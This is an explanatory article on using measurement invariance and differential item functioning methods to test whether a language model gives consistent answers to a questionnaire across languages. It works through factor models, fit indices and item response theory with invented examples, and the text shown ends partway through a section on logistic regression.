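# Testing whether a language model holds the same beliefs across languages with measurement invariance methods

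## What it means for a model to believe the same thing in two languages

A test or questionnaire has measurement invariance if respondents who are alike in the thing it measures have the same probability of giving each answer, regardless of their group or the language they read it in. Psychologists and survey researchers developed ways to test for it because a difference in scores between, say, Germans and Japanese can come from the people or from the questions. The same uncertainty applies to large language models, which can take one questionnaire in dozens of languages and often answer it differently in each.

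In a hypothetical example, a model rates its agreement with the statement "The state should reduce income differences" from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). When asked repeatedly, it gives an average rating of 3.4 in English and 3.0 in Spanish.

### Four explanations for one gap

The model may judge redistribution less favourably in Spanish. Spanish text comes largely from other countries, which have their own arguments about the state, and a model trained on it could have picked up different leanings.

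A model may also answer differently in Spanish because the translated statement means something different. An American reader can take "the state" to mean Ohio or Texas, while "el Estado" means the national government. "Should" can become "debería" or the stronger "debe". Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models the Political Compass, a questionnaire of 62 political statements, in English, Spanish and French. When they checked the official Spanish version against the English, they flagged ten statements for changes in meaning. Wording also matters within a single language. The researchers reworded the English statements by machine-translating them into German and back, and the scores of four of the five models moved by 0.9 to 2.5 points on the economic scale. They collected the two sets of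 answers in separate sessions, so the rewording may not account for all of the change.

The model may also use the answer scale differently in each language. The midpoint of the scale is 3.0, so a model that chooses the midpoint more often in Spanish would produce the gap with no change of view. A systematic preference like this, which does not depend on the question's topic, is an answering habit. *Same Judgment, Different Yes* (Huang, Lu and Cai, 2026) tested eight models on moral questions in six languages and found a preference for "no" on plain yes/no questions in all 48 combinations of model and language. More than half of the variation in the size of this preference was specific to the combination of model and language, so a single correction for each model or each language would not be enough.

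The last possible explanation for the gap is chance. A language model usually draws its answer at random from a range of likely ones, so the same question can get a 3 one time and a 4 the next. A run is one independently sampled answer or one pass through the whole questionnaire. Suppose the ratings have a standard deviation of 0.7 from run to run. With ten runs in each language, the standard error of the gap is 0.7 × √(2/10), about 0.31, so a gap of 0.4 could easily be due to chance. With a hundred runs in each language, the standard error falls to 0.10 and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. More runs don't rule out the other three explanations, though. If a statement is mistranslated, even a thousand runs will only give a more precise estimate of a gap that includes the effect of the mistranslation. *Lost in Translation* (2026), a paper on social bias scores in several languages,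 uses a "noise floor", the difference that the same procedure produces when the language does not change. Its authors knew of no earlier study in their field that had reported one.

### The sense of "belief"

"Belief" here means a stable disposition to give answers that assert the same thing, both across repeated runs and when the question is reworded without changing its meaning. Different answers can assert the same thing. For example, an opponent of redistribution says "no" to "Do you support redistribution?" and "yes" to "Do you oppose redistribution?"

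Dispositionalists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) describes them, hold that to believe something is to be disposed to assent to it, to show surprise if it turns out false, to rely on it in one's plans, and so on. A questionnaire measures only assent, so the definition used here is a narrower version of that view. The same entry explains why the content of a belief need not belong to any one language: "snow is white" and "Schnee ist weiss" mean the same thing, so they express the same proposition. A model therefore believes the same thing in English and Spanish if it is disposed to give answers in both languages that express the same proposition with the same degree of agreement.

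Inferring beliefs from answers is harder than it looks, as a well-known puzzle by the philosopher Saul Kripke shows. Pierre grows up in France, hears of a city called Londres and accepts that it is pretty. Later he lives in London, without realising that it is the same city, and comes to assent to "London is not pretty". He never takes back what he accepted in French. The puzzle rests on two principles, which Holton (2005) sets out in a course handout. The first is that a normal speaker who sincerely assents to a sentence, on reflection, believes what it says. The second is that a translation of a true sentence is also true. Together, they imply that Pierre believes London is pretty and also believes it is not.

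Anyone who treats a model's ratings as opinions and compares them across languages takes both of these steps with less justification. Nobody has shown that a model's assent is sincere or reflective, and the translator is often another machine. Pierre's case also shows that a respondent can give opposite answers in two languages without any mistranslation, response habit or sampling error. The working definition can at least describe him without contradiction, as having one disposition in French and a different one in English.

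Researchers dispute whether models have beliefs in any fuller sense. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) reviews philosophical theories of belief, from those based only on behaviour to those that require internal representations, and concludes that almost all of them allow for beliefs in agents built on language models. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, call it an "ontological error" to infer human traits from a model's scores on human tests without validating the tests for models. Researchers can still test whether a model's answers are consistent across languages, whether they treat those answers as beliefs or only as patterns of output. Levy Yeyati and colleagues treat them as patterns of output, reporting large differences between languages but declining to conclude that a model literally holds different political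 beliefs in each.

### Items and latent variables

Researchers cannot distinguish the four explanations using a single statement, so they use a set of items. An item is one question or statement put to a respondent, and a language version is the whole set in one language, with its instructions and answer options. Researchers assume the answers reflect a latent variable, an unobserved quantity that the items are meant to measure. For the income statement and others like it, the latent variable would be support for redistribution.

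This assumption needs checking for language models, and Smolin and Wilder (2026) developed a way to do so in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They treated a model's belief about a case as a single hidden number between 0 and 1. In each of three domains they took 500 cases (in one domain, patients who might need a test for kidney disease) and asked 16 differently framed questions about each. They then inferred the hidden number from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ordered the held-out answers correctly roughly 80 to 95 percent of the time, but they were much less accurate for weaker models. So a single hidden number can summarise many answers, at least on problems of this kind and with a strong enough model. The result is little evidence about whether that number stays the same when the language changes.

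Comparisons between languages start with the difference between a model's answers to a single item. Sha, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, match each Chinese answer with the same model's English answer to the same item and subtract one from the other. The same subtraction for Spanish and English on the income item gives 3.0 − 3.4 = −0.4. The remaining question is how much of this difference is due to the latent variable.

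### Meredith's definition

The usual definition of measurement invariance comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits it to an earlier paper by Gideon Mellenbergh:

F(X | latent value, group) = F(X | latent value)

X is the answer, F is its distribution (the probability of each possible answer), and the bar means "given". In words, once you know the respondent's latent value, also knowing the group doesn't help you predict the answer. Here the group is the language version.

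Suppose that at some level of support for redistribution, the English item gets a 2 in 10 percent of runs, a 3 in 45 percent, a 4 in 40 percent and a 5 in 5 percent. That averages 3.4. Under invariance the Spanish item must get those same percentages at that same level of support. A matching average is not enough. If the Spanish item got a 2 in 30 percent of runs and a 4 in the other 70, it would also average 3.4, and it would break the definition. (Meredith defines a weaker form as well, which compares only averages, variances and covariances, and factor analysts work with a ladder of stricter and looser levels.)

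The equation allows the groups to differ on the latent variable, and Meredith assumes that latent value and group are related. A questionnaire can therefore be invariant even if the model supports redistribution less in Spanish than in English. The gap in scores reflects that difference in support only if the questionnaire is invariant. Invariance also holds only for the groups compared. Meredith warns that a test that works the same way for men and women may not do so once each sex is divided by age. Similarly, invariance between English and Spanish does not guarantee invariance between Mexican and Castilian Spanish.

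### Differential item functioning and impact

An item that breaks the equation has differential item functioning, or DIF, meaning that respondents who are equal on the latent variable answer it differently in the two groups. Impact is a true difference between the groups on the latent variable. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2002), in *Different Kinds of DIF*, insist on distinguishing the two. An item in an intelligence test has DIF if men do better on it than women of equal intelligence. If men do better because their average intelligence is higher, the difference is impact. Usage varies a little. Zumbo recounts that "DIF" replaced "item bias" because the older term had become politically charged, and he uses "item impact" for DIF that arises from a true difference in ability. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Is difference in Measurement outcome between Groups differential Responding,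 Bias or disparity?*, use "impact" for the true group difference, which is close to its meaning here.

Further items are what make the distinction usable. Add two statements to the income example, one worded against redistribution and one that the model rejects in English. Each explanation then predicts its own pattern of Spanish averages (all the numbers are invented):

| | "The state should reduce income differences" | "Large income differences are acceptable" | "Everyone should earn the same wage" |
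|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.4 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Spanish, if support for redistribution has fallen | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| Spanish, if only the income statement is mistranslated | 3.0 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| Spanish, if the model picks lower numbers | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| Spanish, if the model always picks the midpoint | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The income column is the same in all four Spanish rows. The reversed statement reveals a habit of picking lower numbers, but the third statement is needed to distinguish a fall in support from a shift toward the midpoint. Real answers will mix several of these patterns and contain noise, so the statistical methods need many more than three items.

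An item can have DIF even when it is translated well. Borsboom and colleagues imagine a questionnaire that measures height, with the item "I would do well on a basketball team". A woman of 5.8 feet says yes, because she pictures a women's team, and a man of the same height says no. The item has DIF, although both answered sensibly relative to their own group. "Income differences" could work the same way. A model may answer about the United States in English and about Argentina or Spain in Spanish, and the same principle applied to different countries will give different ratings.

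### Why matching answers settle so little

A translation error can hide a real difference between languages. If the model's support is 0.4 lower in Spanish but a milder translation raises the rating by 0.4, both versions average 3.4. Totals over many items can hide even more. Sühr and colleagues point out that a model that gives the same reply to everything can look balanced on a questionnaire with reversed items, because a constant 4 counts as 4 on the ordinary items and 2 on the reversed ones, for an average of 3. Such a model would get identical moderate scores in every language even though its replies don't depend on what the items say. Their paper compares models with people, and they call similar total scores "neither necessary nor sufficient" evidence of a shared trait, but the same arithmetic applies to comparisons between languages.

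Answers can also differ while the judgment stays the same. Huang and colleagues give the example "Do you not agree?" A Japanese speaker who disagrees can answer *hai*, "yes", to confirm the negative, while an English speaker who disagrees may say either "yes" or "no". If "yes" is counted as agreement, two speakers who both disagree can appear to hold different opinions.

### Facts and values

Comparing a model's answers across languages is easier when the item has a correct answer. If a model accepts "Canberra is the capital of Australia" in English and rejects it in Spanish, the Spanish answer is wrong. The latent variable is then knowledge or ability, and the researcher can score each language version against an answer key before comparing the two. Rival explanations remain, since a translated question may be harder than the original or have a different correct answer. *Does Item Response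 Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares how hard translated test questions are for models in different languages. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, the difficulty rankings of the questions in different European languages correlate at only 0.60 to 0.67, though the rankings are more consistent for science questions than for the rest.

The income statement has no correct answer, so neither 3.4 nor 3.0 is a mistake, and the English figure is not the standard just because someone wrote the English version first. Evidence about whether the model holds the same belief in both languages has to come from the pattern of its answers across items, wordings and runs. Whether a model should answer the same way in every language is a separate question. Even factual answers should sometimes differ, since the legal drinking age depends on where the person asking lives. Political questionnaires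 also tend to mix factual items with items about values. "Redistribution slows economic growth" is a contested factual claim, and a model could answer it differently in English and Spanish while valuing equality just as much in both.

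## Multigroup factor models: does a questionnaire measure the same thing in each group?

Meredith's definition leaves open how the latent variable is related to the answers. Factor analysts assume the simplest relation, a straight line:

x = intercept + loading × latent value + error

Here x is one respondent's answer to one item. The intercept is the expected answer when the latent variable is zero, and the loading is how much the expected answer rises with each unit of the latent variable. The error is everything else that affects the answer, and it averages zero. In a multigroup factor model, each item has its own intercept, loading and error variance in each group, and each group has its own mean and variance on the latent variable. Leitgöb, Seddig and colleagues (2023), in *Measurement invariance in the social sciences*, trace the method to Karl Jöreskog's 1971 work and describe it as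 still the main tool for testing invariance.

The latent variable has no natural unit, so researchers usually set its mean to 0 and its variance to 1 in a reference group and measure everyone else from there. Suppose that on such a scale a model's support for redistribution is 0.5 in both English and Spanish. The income statement has a loading of 0.8 in both languages, but its intercept is 3.0 in English and 2.6 in Spanish. The expected ratings are then:

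English: 3.0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.4

Spanish: 2.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.0

This is the gap from the opening example, and here none of it comes from the model's attitude. But nobody can observe an intercept or a latent value directly, and an intercept of 3.0 with a latent value of 0 would also give a Spanish average of 3.0. Again, we have to use the other items to choose between the explanations. If four more statements with the same loading average 3.4 in both languages, support has probably not fallen.

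### The levels of invariance

Researchers test invariance in steps, forcing more of the parameters to be equal at each one.

| Level | What is equal across groups | What researchers may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which items belong to which latent variable | Nothing yet |
| Metric | The loadings as well | Covariances and unstandardised regression slopes |
| Scalar | The intercepts as well | Latent means too |
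| Strict | The error variances as well | The same as for scalar |

Configural invariance means only that the same items load on the same factor in every group. Equal loadings also give the latent variable the same unit. If the income statement had a loading of 0.8 in English and 0.4 in Spanish, the same rise in support would move the English rating twice as far. With equal intercepts, the gap between the two ratings would grow with support, from 0 at a latent value of 0 to 0.8 at a latent value of 2. Once the loadings are equal, a researcher can compare relationships, such as how much a model's support rises when the prompt describes a poor user. Comparing levels of support also requires equal intercepts, because a difference in intercepts changes the average rating even when support is the same.

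Leitgöb and colleagues note that most applied researchers skip strict invariance because it makes no further comparison of means or associations possible. But Meredith's full definition requires something like it. The two versions in the earlier example both averaged 3.4, but the variance was 0.54 in English and 0.84 in Spanish, where every rating was a 2 or a 4. That item could pass a test of scalar invariance but would fail a test of strict invariance.

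### Judging whether a level holds

Each level is a special case of the one before, so the stricter model can never fit the data better, and researchers measure how much worse it fits. The oldest measure is chi-square, which grows as the means and covariances implied by the model get further from those in the data. If the added constraints are true, the difference in chi-square between the two models has a known distribution.

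*Invariance analyses in large-scale studies*, an OECD working paper by Van de Vijver, Avvisati and colleagues (2019), gives an example from the European Social Survey, which asked 12,981 people in France the same three questions about admitting immigrants over seven rounds between 2002 and 2014. Each round is a group. The configural model had a chi-square of 0 because, with three items and one latent variable, it has as many parameters as there are observed means, variances and covariances, and so fits any data perfectly. Requiring equal loadings across rounds raised chi-square to 79, and requiring equal intercepts as well raised it to 233. The second step added 12 constraints and raised chi-square by 153. If those constraints were all true, a rise of more than 21 would happen only one time in twenty.

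The intercepts differ between rounds according to that test. But chi-square grows with sample size, so even trivial differences are significant in a survey this large. The problem is worse with a language model, because the researcher chooses the number of runs and can make almost any difference significant by adding more.

Researchers therefore rely more on two other indices. The comparative fit index (CFI) measures how much better the model fits than one in which the items are unrelated, with 1 as the best value. The root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) measures misfit per degree of freedom, with 0 as the best value. Based on a simulation study, Chen (2007) recommended accepting the stricter model if CFI falls by no more than 0.01. In the French data it fell by 0.003 and then by 0.007, so both steps pass. Sources differ on the limit Chen set for RMSEA. Bratt (2025), in *Benefits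 of a Pragmatic Approach*, reports a maximum rise of 0.015, and Van de Vijver and colleagues report 0.03. The French intercepts pass under either limit, with a rise of 0.005.

These limits are rules of thumb from simulated surveys. Rutkowski and Svetina later ran simulations with 10 or 20 groups and arrived at a much tighter limit on the change in CFI, 0.004. It is an open question which limits, if any, suit a language model's answers. The change in CFI also doesn't measure how far the unequal intercepts have moved the latent means, which is what someone comparing two languages wants to know.

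### Ratings with only a few options

The straight-line model treats ratings as continuous, but respondents can only choose 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. Baghaei, Strietholt and Christiansen (2026), in *A large-scale empirical investigation of measurement invariance decisions*, warn that this can distort the results when there are few options or when answers cluster at one end. The usual alternative assumes that each rating reflects a continuous degree of agreement, which thresholds divide into the available options. A five-point scale has four thresholds, which replace the intercept. Scalar invariance then means equal loadings and thresholds across groups.

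In this form, the degree of agreement with the income statement is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, plus an error with a standard deviation of 1. Thresholds at −0.88 (between 2 and 3), 0.53 (between 3 and 4) and 2.04 (between 4 and 5) reproduce the earlier distribution of English ratings. Suppose the Spanish label for option 4 sounds like a firmer commitment than "agree", which moves the middle threshold from 0.53 to 1.0. The share of 3s rises from 45 to 63 percent, the share of 4s falls from 40 to 22 percent, and the average drops from 3.4 to 3.2 with no change in attitude. A single intercept describes this badly because the new label mostly affects respondents who were hesitating between 3 and 4 and hardly affects those with extreme views.

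### A bias that all the items share

So far the unbiased items have given the biased one away. Suppose instead that the Spanish version lowers all five statements by 0.4. Each has a loading of 0.8, and the model's support is still 0.5. Every Spanish average is then

3.0 − 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 3.0

If the items are unbiased and support has fallen by 0.5, to zero, every Spanish average is

3.0 + 0.8 × 0 = 3.0

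The two cases have the same means. They also have the same covariances, since adding a constant to an item does not change how it varies with the others. Chi-square, CFI and RMSEA are therefore identical, and the scalar model fits perfectly in both. More runs would not distinguish the cases, and neither would more items if they all had the same bias.

In general, a bias is undetectable when it shifts each item in proportion to its loading. If item j shifts by its loading times some constant c, its mean becomes

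intercept + loading × (latent mean + c)

and the data contain no information that separates c from the latent mean. Reversed items still expose a habit of picking lower numbers, because their loadings are negative. Items with unequal loadings offer some protection as well. A uniform drop of 0.4 corresponds to a latent difference of 0.5 for an item with a loading of 0.8 and of 1.0 for an item with a loading of 0.4, so no single latent difference explains both. But a bias can follow the content of the items. Spanish instructions that make the model think of a corrupt government could lower its agreement with every statement in favour of redistribution and raise its agreement with every statement against it. A factor model would register this as a change of attitude.

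Something similar happened in Round 10 of the European Social Survey, when nine of the 31 countries replaced interviewers with a self-completed questionnaire during the pandemic. Bratt expected people in those countries to report less trust in other people and in politics, since they had no interviewer to impress. Reported trust did fall there in Round 10, and it recovered in Round 11, when the interviewers returned. Countries that had kept interviewers had no such drop. An invariance test across 23 countries did not reveal the problem. It flagged 18 percent of the parameters for political trust in Round 10, against 27 percent in the round before and 23 percent in the round after. The figures for trust in other people were 7, 8 and 11 percent. Bratt could identify the problem only because he knew about the change of method and could compare neighbouring rounds.

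This is evidence against Leitgöb and colleagues' claim that invariance "simply guarantees that the measures at hand can be compared". A failed test suggests that at least some items work differently between groups, but a test can also pass when all the items share a bias. Such a bias is plausible when a model answers in two languages, because all the items in each language share the instructions, the answer options and the language itself.

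### When only some of the items are biased

Full scalar invariance is rare, so statisticians have developed ways to compare group means without it. All of them need an assumption about which differences between groups are bias.

The oldest is partial invariance, which Byrne, Shavelson and Muthén proposed in 1989. The researcher starts from the scalar model, finds the equality constraint that worsens the fit most, lets that parameter differ between groups, and repeats this until the fit is acceptable. The items that still have equal loadings and intercepts put the groups on a common scale, and by convention two such items are enough. In the example, the researcher would free the intercept of the income statement, and the other four statements would then give a latent difference of zero. According to Leitgöb and colleagues, a few simulation studies found partial invariance insufficient, while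 a more detailed one from 2019 found that it works under a range of conditions. The search can also free the wrong parameter, since the largest misfit in one sample may be due to chance.

Asparouhov and Muthén's 2014 alignment method replaces the search with a single calculation. It starts from the configural model, in which every loading and intercept is free. The latent means are arbitrary in this model, because changing a group's intercepts can offset any change in its latent mean. Alignment chooses the means and variances that minimize the total difference between the groups' loadings and intercepts. It counts each difference by roughly its square root, so one large difference adds less to the total than several small ones with the same sum.

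The table compares two situations in the five-item example. In the first, only the income statement is 0.4 lower in Spanish. In the second, each of the other four statements is 0.4 lower instead. The penalty is the sum of the square roots of the differences that remain in the intercepts.

| What is lower in Spanish | Penalty if support is the same | Penalty if support is 0.5 lower |
|---|---|---|
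| Only the income statement | 0.63 | 2.53 |
| The other four statements | 2.53 | 0.63 |

In the first situation, the penalty is lowest when there is no difference in support, and alignment identifies the income statement as biased. A simple average of the five items would give a latent difference of 0.1, with a penalty of 1.70. In the second situation, alignment estimates that support fell by 0.5 and again identifies the income statement as biased. That is correct if support really fell and the Spanish income statement is too easy to agree with. But if the translator made the same mistake in the other four statements, then support did not fall and the income statement is the only unbiased one. Alignment gets this case wrong because it treats the shift shared by most items as the real difference.

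Researchers have not settled how large the majority must be. Van de Vijver and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that the means are probably comparable if no more than 25 percent of the parameters differ. Leitgöb and colleagues put the figure at 20 percent, but add that alignment can work with half of the parameters unequal if the true pattern is also the simplest one that explains the data.

The percentage of flagged parameters can be misleading. In the French immigration data, alignment flagged 14 percent of the loadings and 24 percent of the intercepts, so the comparison passed. But seven of the eight flagged parameters belonged to the last two rounds, including all three intercepts in Round 6. The French also appear most willing to admit immigrants in those two rounds. Van de Vijver and colleagues themselves caution that the percentage does not reflect the pattern or size of the differences,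 and they advise looking more closely at each group.

Bayesian approximate invariance assumes instead that nearly every parameter differs a little between groups and that the differences cancel out. The researcher lets two intercepts differ, but gives the difference a prior distribution (a statement of what is plausible before seeing the data) centred on zero with a small variance. A variance of 0.01 means a standard deviation of 0.1, so about 95 percent of the differences should lie between −0.2 and 0.2. The difference of 0.4 in the income statement would be four standard deviations from zero. When a difference is that large, the prior pulls the deviant intercept towards the average and pushes the sound ones away from their true values, so the method suits many slight changes of nuance better than one bad mistranslation. Researchers also haven't settled how large the variance should be.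 Leitgöb and colleagues recommend trying several values and report that a model can fit well and still change how countries rank.

### How often human surveys pass

Questionnaires for people almost never show full scalar invariance between two language versions that also come from different countries, and they show it even less often across dozens of countries. In the largest recent count, Baghaei and colleagues tested 33 questionnaire scales from the 2023 round of ICILS, an international study of computer skills, with answers from 132,889 students and 60,835 teachers in 32 education systems. They used the threshold version of the factor model and the stricter limits for many groups.

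| Result | Scales out of 33 |
|---|---|
| Configural invariance | 14 |
| Metric invariance | 6 |
| Scalar invariance | 1 |

They then examined the same data with item response models, which describe the probability of each answer as a curve. For each item, they measured how far each country's actual answers lay from a single international curve. Of the 33 scales, 32 passed under one version of the model and 31 under a slightly more flexible version.

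Some of this contradiction comes from the methods, which test different things. The factor model imposes all the equalities at once, and small misfits add up over 32 systems. The item response analysis is used to find single items that are far out of line. Much of the contradiction, though, comes from the cutoffs. The researchers flagged an item if its distance from the common curve exceeded 0.25. Oliveri and von Davier, who introduced this use of the measure, recommended 0.10, and by that standard every one of the 33 scales has at least one item that fails in at least one country. In the factor analysis, 16 of the 19 scales that failed at the configural level had an acceptable CFI and failed only on RMSEA. Chen's looser cutoffs for the later steps would have raised the number of scales with scalar invariance from one to four. So "1 of 33" and "32 of 33" both depend partly on the cutoffs,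 although no usual choice of cutoffs would get most of the scales through the factor test.

Baghaei and colleagues summarise other studies with similar results. Courtney and colleagues compared nine countries two at a time, which is closer to a comparison of two languages. All 36 pairs had configural invariance, a quarter had metric invariance and one had scalar invariance. Ding and colleagues found metric but not scalar invariance across 80 groups. Results are better when the groups are few or similar. Gorges and colleagues, with two or three groups, found mostly metric and at least partial scalar invariance. Bratt found that the trust questions in the European Social Survey lack scalar invariance across countries but have it over time within several countries, including Germany, Italy and Sweden.

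These figures are a reason to expect some failures when a language model takes a translated questionnaire, but they don't predict how many. People who answer in different languages usually also live in different countries, with different governments and school systems. Any failures caused by those differences need not occur when the same model answers in both languages.

### Does a failed test matter?

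If nearly every questionnaire fails, either most international comparisons are worthless or the test is too strict. Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2023), in *Non-invariance? An Overstated Problem With Misconceived Causes*, argue that the test is at fault. On a scale with fixed ends, a group whose average is near one end can't vary much. Ratings from 1 to 5 with an average of 3 can have a variance of up to 4, but with an average of 4.8 the maximum is 0.76. Items that hardly vary usually can't correlate strongly, so the loadings change even if everyone understands the questions identically. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that cultures read the items differently. Welzel and colleagues also found that non-invariance made no difference to how their constructs related to other variables, which they consider the better test of a measure.

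Bratt sets out two further arguments they make. The first is that a factor model may be the wrong kind of model, because it assumes that the items correlate as effects of a single underlying cause. A survey can measure drinking by adding up glasses of beer and wine even if beer drinkers don't tend to drink more wine, and an index of values might work in the same way. The second is that country averages are more trustworthy than individual answers, because random errors cancel out over thousands of people.

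In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2023) reply that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for treating values like glasses of beer. They answer the arithmetic by pointing to factor models with thresholds, which allow for answers that pile up at the end of a scale. They also object that checking a measure against other variables assumes what is in dispute, since a correlation across countries is meaningful only if the scores are comparable. In their rejoinder, *Against the Mainstream*, Welzel, Kruse and Brunkert (2023) maintain that non-invariance is an artefact of different averages on closed scales and offer a mathematical proof.

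The ICILS results favour Meuleman and colleagues on the arithmetic. Baghaei and colleagues used thresholds, and still only one of the 14 scales that passed the configural step reached scalar invariance, so crowding at the ends of the scale is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The argument from averages is also weaker than it looks, because averaging removes random error but leaves any error that everyone in a country shares, which is the kind an invariance test is meant to detect. Fischer, Karl and colleagues (2023), in *Evidence of Validity Does not Rule out Systematic Bias*, take a middle position. They agree that researchers shouldn't rely narrowly on a single tool such as the multigroup factor model, but argue that a scale can correlate with other variables as expected and still be biased.

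Welzel and colleagues have a stronger case on the practical consequences. Bratt compared simple country averages for trust in other people with scores from the alignment method, which corrects for unequal parameters, and the two correlated at 0.994 or more in every round of the European Social Survey. The correlation was lower in some comparisons over time within one country, such as political trust in Belgium, where it was only 0.79. The simple averages also made the differences between countries look more certain than the aligned scores did.

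Yang and Ma (2026), in *Reconsidering Global Comparisons of Scientist Trustworthiness*, reanalysed a survey of trust in scientists in 68 countries and regions. The survey had metric but not scalar invariance. In their aligned ranking, 62 of the 68 changed places, by a median of three. Most of that movement came not from correcting bias but from dropping two of the questionnaire's four aspects of trust, for which alignment gave no usable results. Dropping them moved 62 countries and regions even without alignment. When the rankings being compared used the same two aspects, alignment moved 36, by a median of one place.

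Biased scores can still rank countries correctly, because the true differences between countries such as Denmark and Bulgaria can be much larger than the bias. But when one model answers in two languages, the true difference may be zero, and then even a small bias accounts for the whole gap. Instead of testing invariance, Welzel and colleagues prefer to correlate group averages with an outside variable, which requires many groups. Two languages give only two points, which always lie on a straight line. Sterner and Goretzko (2026), in *The mismeasure of comparability*, question how much such correlations can establish even for large surveys. They agree, however, that invariance tests should no longer be used to decide whether groups can be compared at all, and that researchers should look at how much a given violation matters.

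## Differential item functioning: finding the items that behave differently

When a multigroup factor model fits badly, researchers know that something in the questionnaire works differently in the two groups, but they still have to find the items responsible and measure how much each one matters. Test makers developed methods for this because they must decide question by question what to keep in an exam. Most of these methods draw on item response theory, which is also the source of the curves in the second ICILS analysis.

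### Item response models

The simplest model has one parameter per item and applies to answers that are either right or wrong:

P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the respondent's ability and b is the item's difficulty, both measured on the same scale. A respondent whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50 percent chance of answering correctly. The chance is 73 percent if ability is one unit above the difficulty and 27 percent if it is one unit below. Statisticians call this unit a logit because θ − b is the natural logarithm of the odds of a correct answer.

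This one-parameter model, or Rasch model, assumes that every item separates strong from weak respondents equally sharply. The two-parameter model drops that assumption and multiplies θ − b by the item's discrimination, a. With a discrimination of 2, the chances one unit above and below the difficulty become 88 and 12 percent. The three-parameter model adds a floor, c, for guessing:

P(right) = c + (1 − c) / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

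On a question with four options, c might be 0.25. Even the weakest respondents would then get a quarter of these questions right, and someone whose ability equals the difficulty would have a 62.5 percent chance. The discrimination corresponds to a loading in the factor model, and the difficulty to an intercept with the sign reversed, since a harder item has a lower expected score.

For attitude scales, the usual choice is the graded response model, which Fumiko Samejima published in 1969. It has one curve for each step up the answer scale:

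P(rating of r or higher) = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b_r))

The probability of a 3 is the probability of a 3 or higher minus the probability of a 4 or higher. This is the threshold model from the previous section with a slightly different curve. For the income statement, a discrimination of 2 and thresholds of −0.60, 0.60 and 1.97 for ratings of 3, 4 and 5 reproduce the English ratings, which average 3.4, at a support of 0.5. Difficulty now means how hard it is to agree. If the Spanish wording sounds stronger and every threshold rises by 0.5, the average at the same support falls to 3.0.

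### Uniform and non-uniform DIF

In these models, DIF means that an item's parameters differ between groups. The table shows the chance of a right answer to an English item with a difficulty of 0 and a discrimination of 1, and to two Spanish versions of it. One version has a higher difficulty (1.1) and the other a lower discrimination (0.5).

| Ability | English | Spanish, higher difficulty | Spanish, lower discrimination |
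|---|---|---|---|
| −2.2 | 10% | 4% | 25% |
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 75% | 75% |

An item has uniform DIF when only its difficulty differs between languages. Here the odds of a right answer are three times as high in English as in Spanish at every ability level, though the gap in percentage points varies from 6 to 25. An item has non-uniform DIF when its discrimination differs, which makes the odds ratio depend on ability. In this case, weak respondents do better in Spanish and strong ones do worse. On an attitude scale, a vague translation could have this effect, because the rating would depend less on the respondent's view.

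In their review *Differential Item Functioning*, Wallin and Huang (2026) express both kinds in one formula. At ability θ, the difference in log odds between the groups is δ + γθ, where δ is the uniform part and γ the non-uniform part. They add that the two groups' curves need not cross near the respondents' actual abilities, so non-uniform DIF can still favour one group across that whole range.

### Three detectors

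Nathan Mantel and William Haenszel published their method in 1959 for medical data, and Holland and Thayer brought it to testing in 1988. It starts by grouping respondents who have the same or a similar total score. Within each group, or stratum, it compares the odds of a right answer in the two languages. Suppose 80 people take a test in English and 80 others take it in Spanish, and two strata are enough:

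| Stratum | English right | English wrong | Spanish right | Spanish wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores | 20 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| High scores | 36 | 4 | 30 | 10 |

In the low stratum the odds are 20/20 = 1 in English and 10/30 = 1/3 in Spanish, so the odds ratio is 3. In the high stratum the odds are 9 and 3, and the ratio is again 3. To combine the strata, multiply English right by Spanish wrong in each, divide by the number of people in the stratum and add up the results. Then do the same with English wrong and Spanish right, and divide the first sum by the second:

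(20 × 30/80 + 36 × 10/80) / (20 × 10/80 + 4 × 30/80) = 12/4 = 3

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), an American testing organisation, converts this common odds ratio to its own scale of item difficulty:

−2.35 × ln 3 = −2.58

The minus sign means that the item is harder in Spanish. *Using Statistical and Judgmental Reviews to Identify and Interpret Translation Differential Item Functioning* (Gierl, Rogers and Klinger, 1999) sets out the ETS classes. DIF is negligible (class A) below 1 in absolute value, moderate (B) from 1 to 1.5 and large (C) from 1.5 upward, and for B and C it must also differ significantly from zero. In terms of odds ratios, the boundaries are about 1.5 and 1.9. The DIF in the example is significant, with a chi-square of 7.3 against a critical value of 3.84, so the item falls in class C. But with 160 respondents, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −0.8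 to −4.4, so the true DIF could still be negligible.

Mantel-Haenszel can miss non-uniform DIF because it averages over the strata. Swapping the English and Spanish results in the high stratum makes Spanish speakers do worse among low scorers and better among high scorers. The common odds ratio is then 9/7, or about 1.3, which gives an index of −0.59 and puts the item in class A. The method also uses the total score to measure ability. Wallin and Huang point out that the total holds all the information about ability only under the Rasch model. If items vary in discrimination, a fair item can appear to have DIF when the two groups differ in average ability.

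Logistic regression also matches respondents on the total score in its basic form, but it can detect both kinds of DIF. The ordinal version, for rating scales, predicts the log odds of a rating of r or higher in three steps:

1. α_r + β₁ × score
2. α_r + β₁ × score + β₂ × language
3. α_r + β₁ × score + β₂ × language + β₃ × score × language

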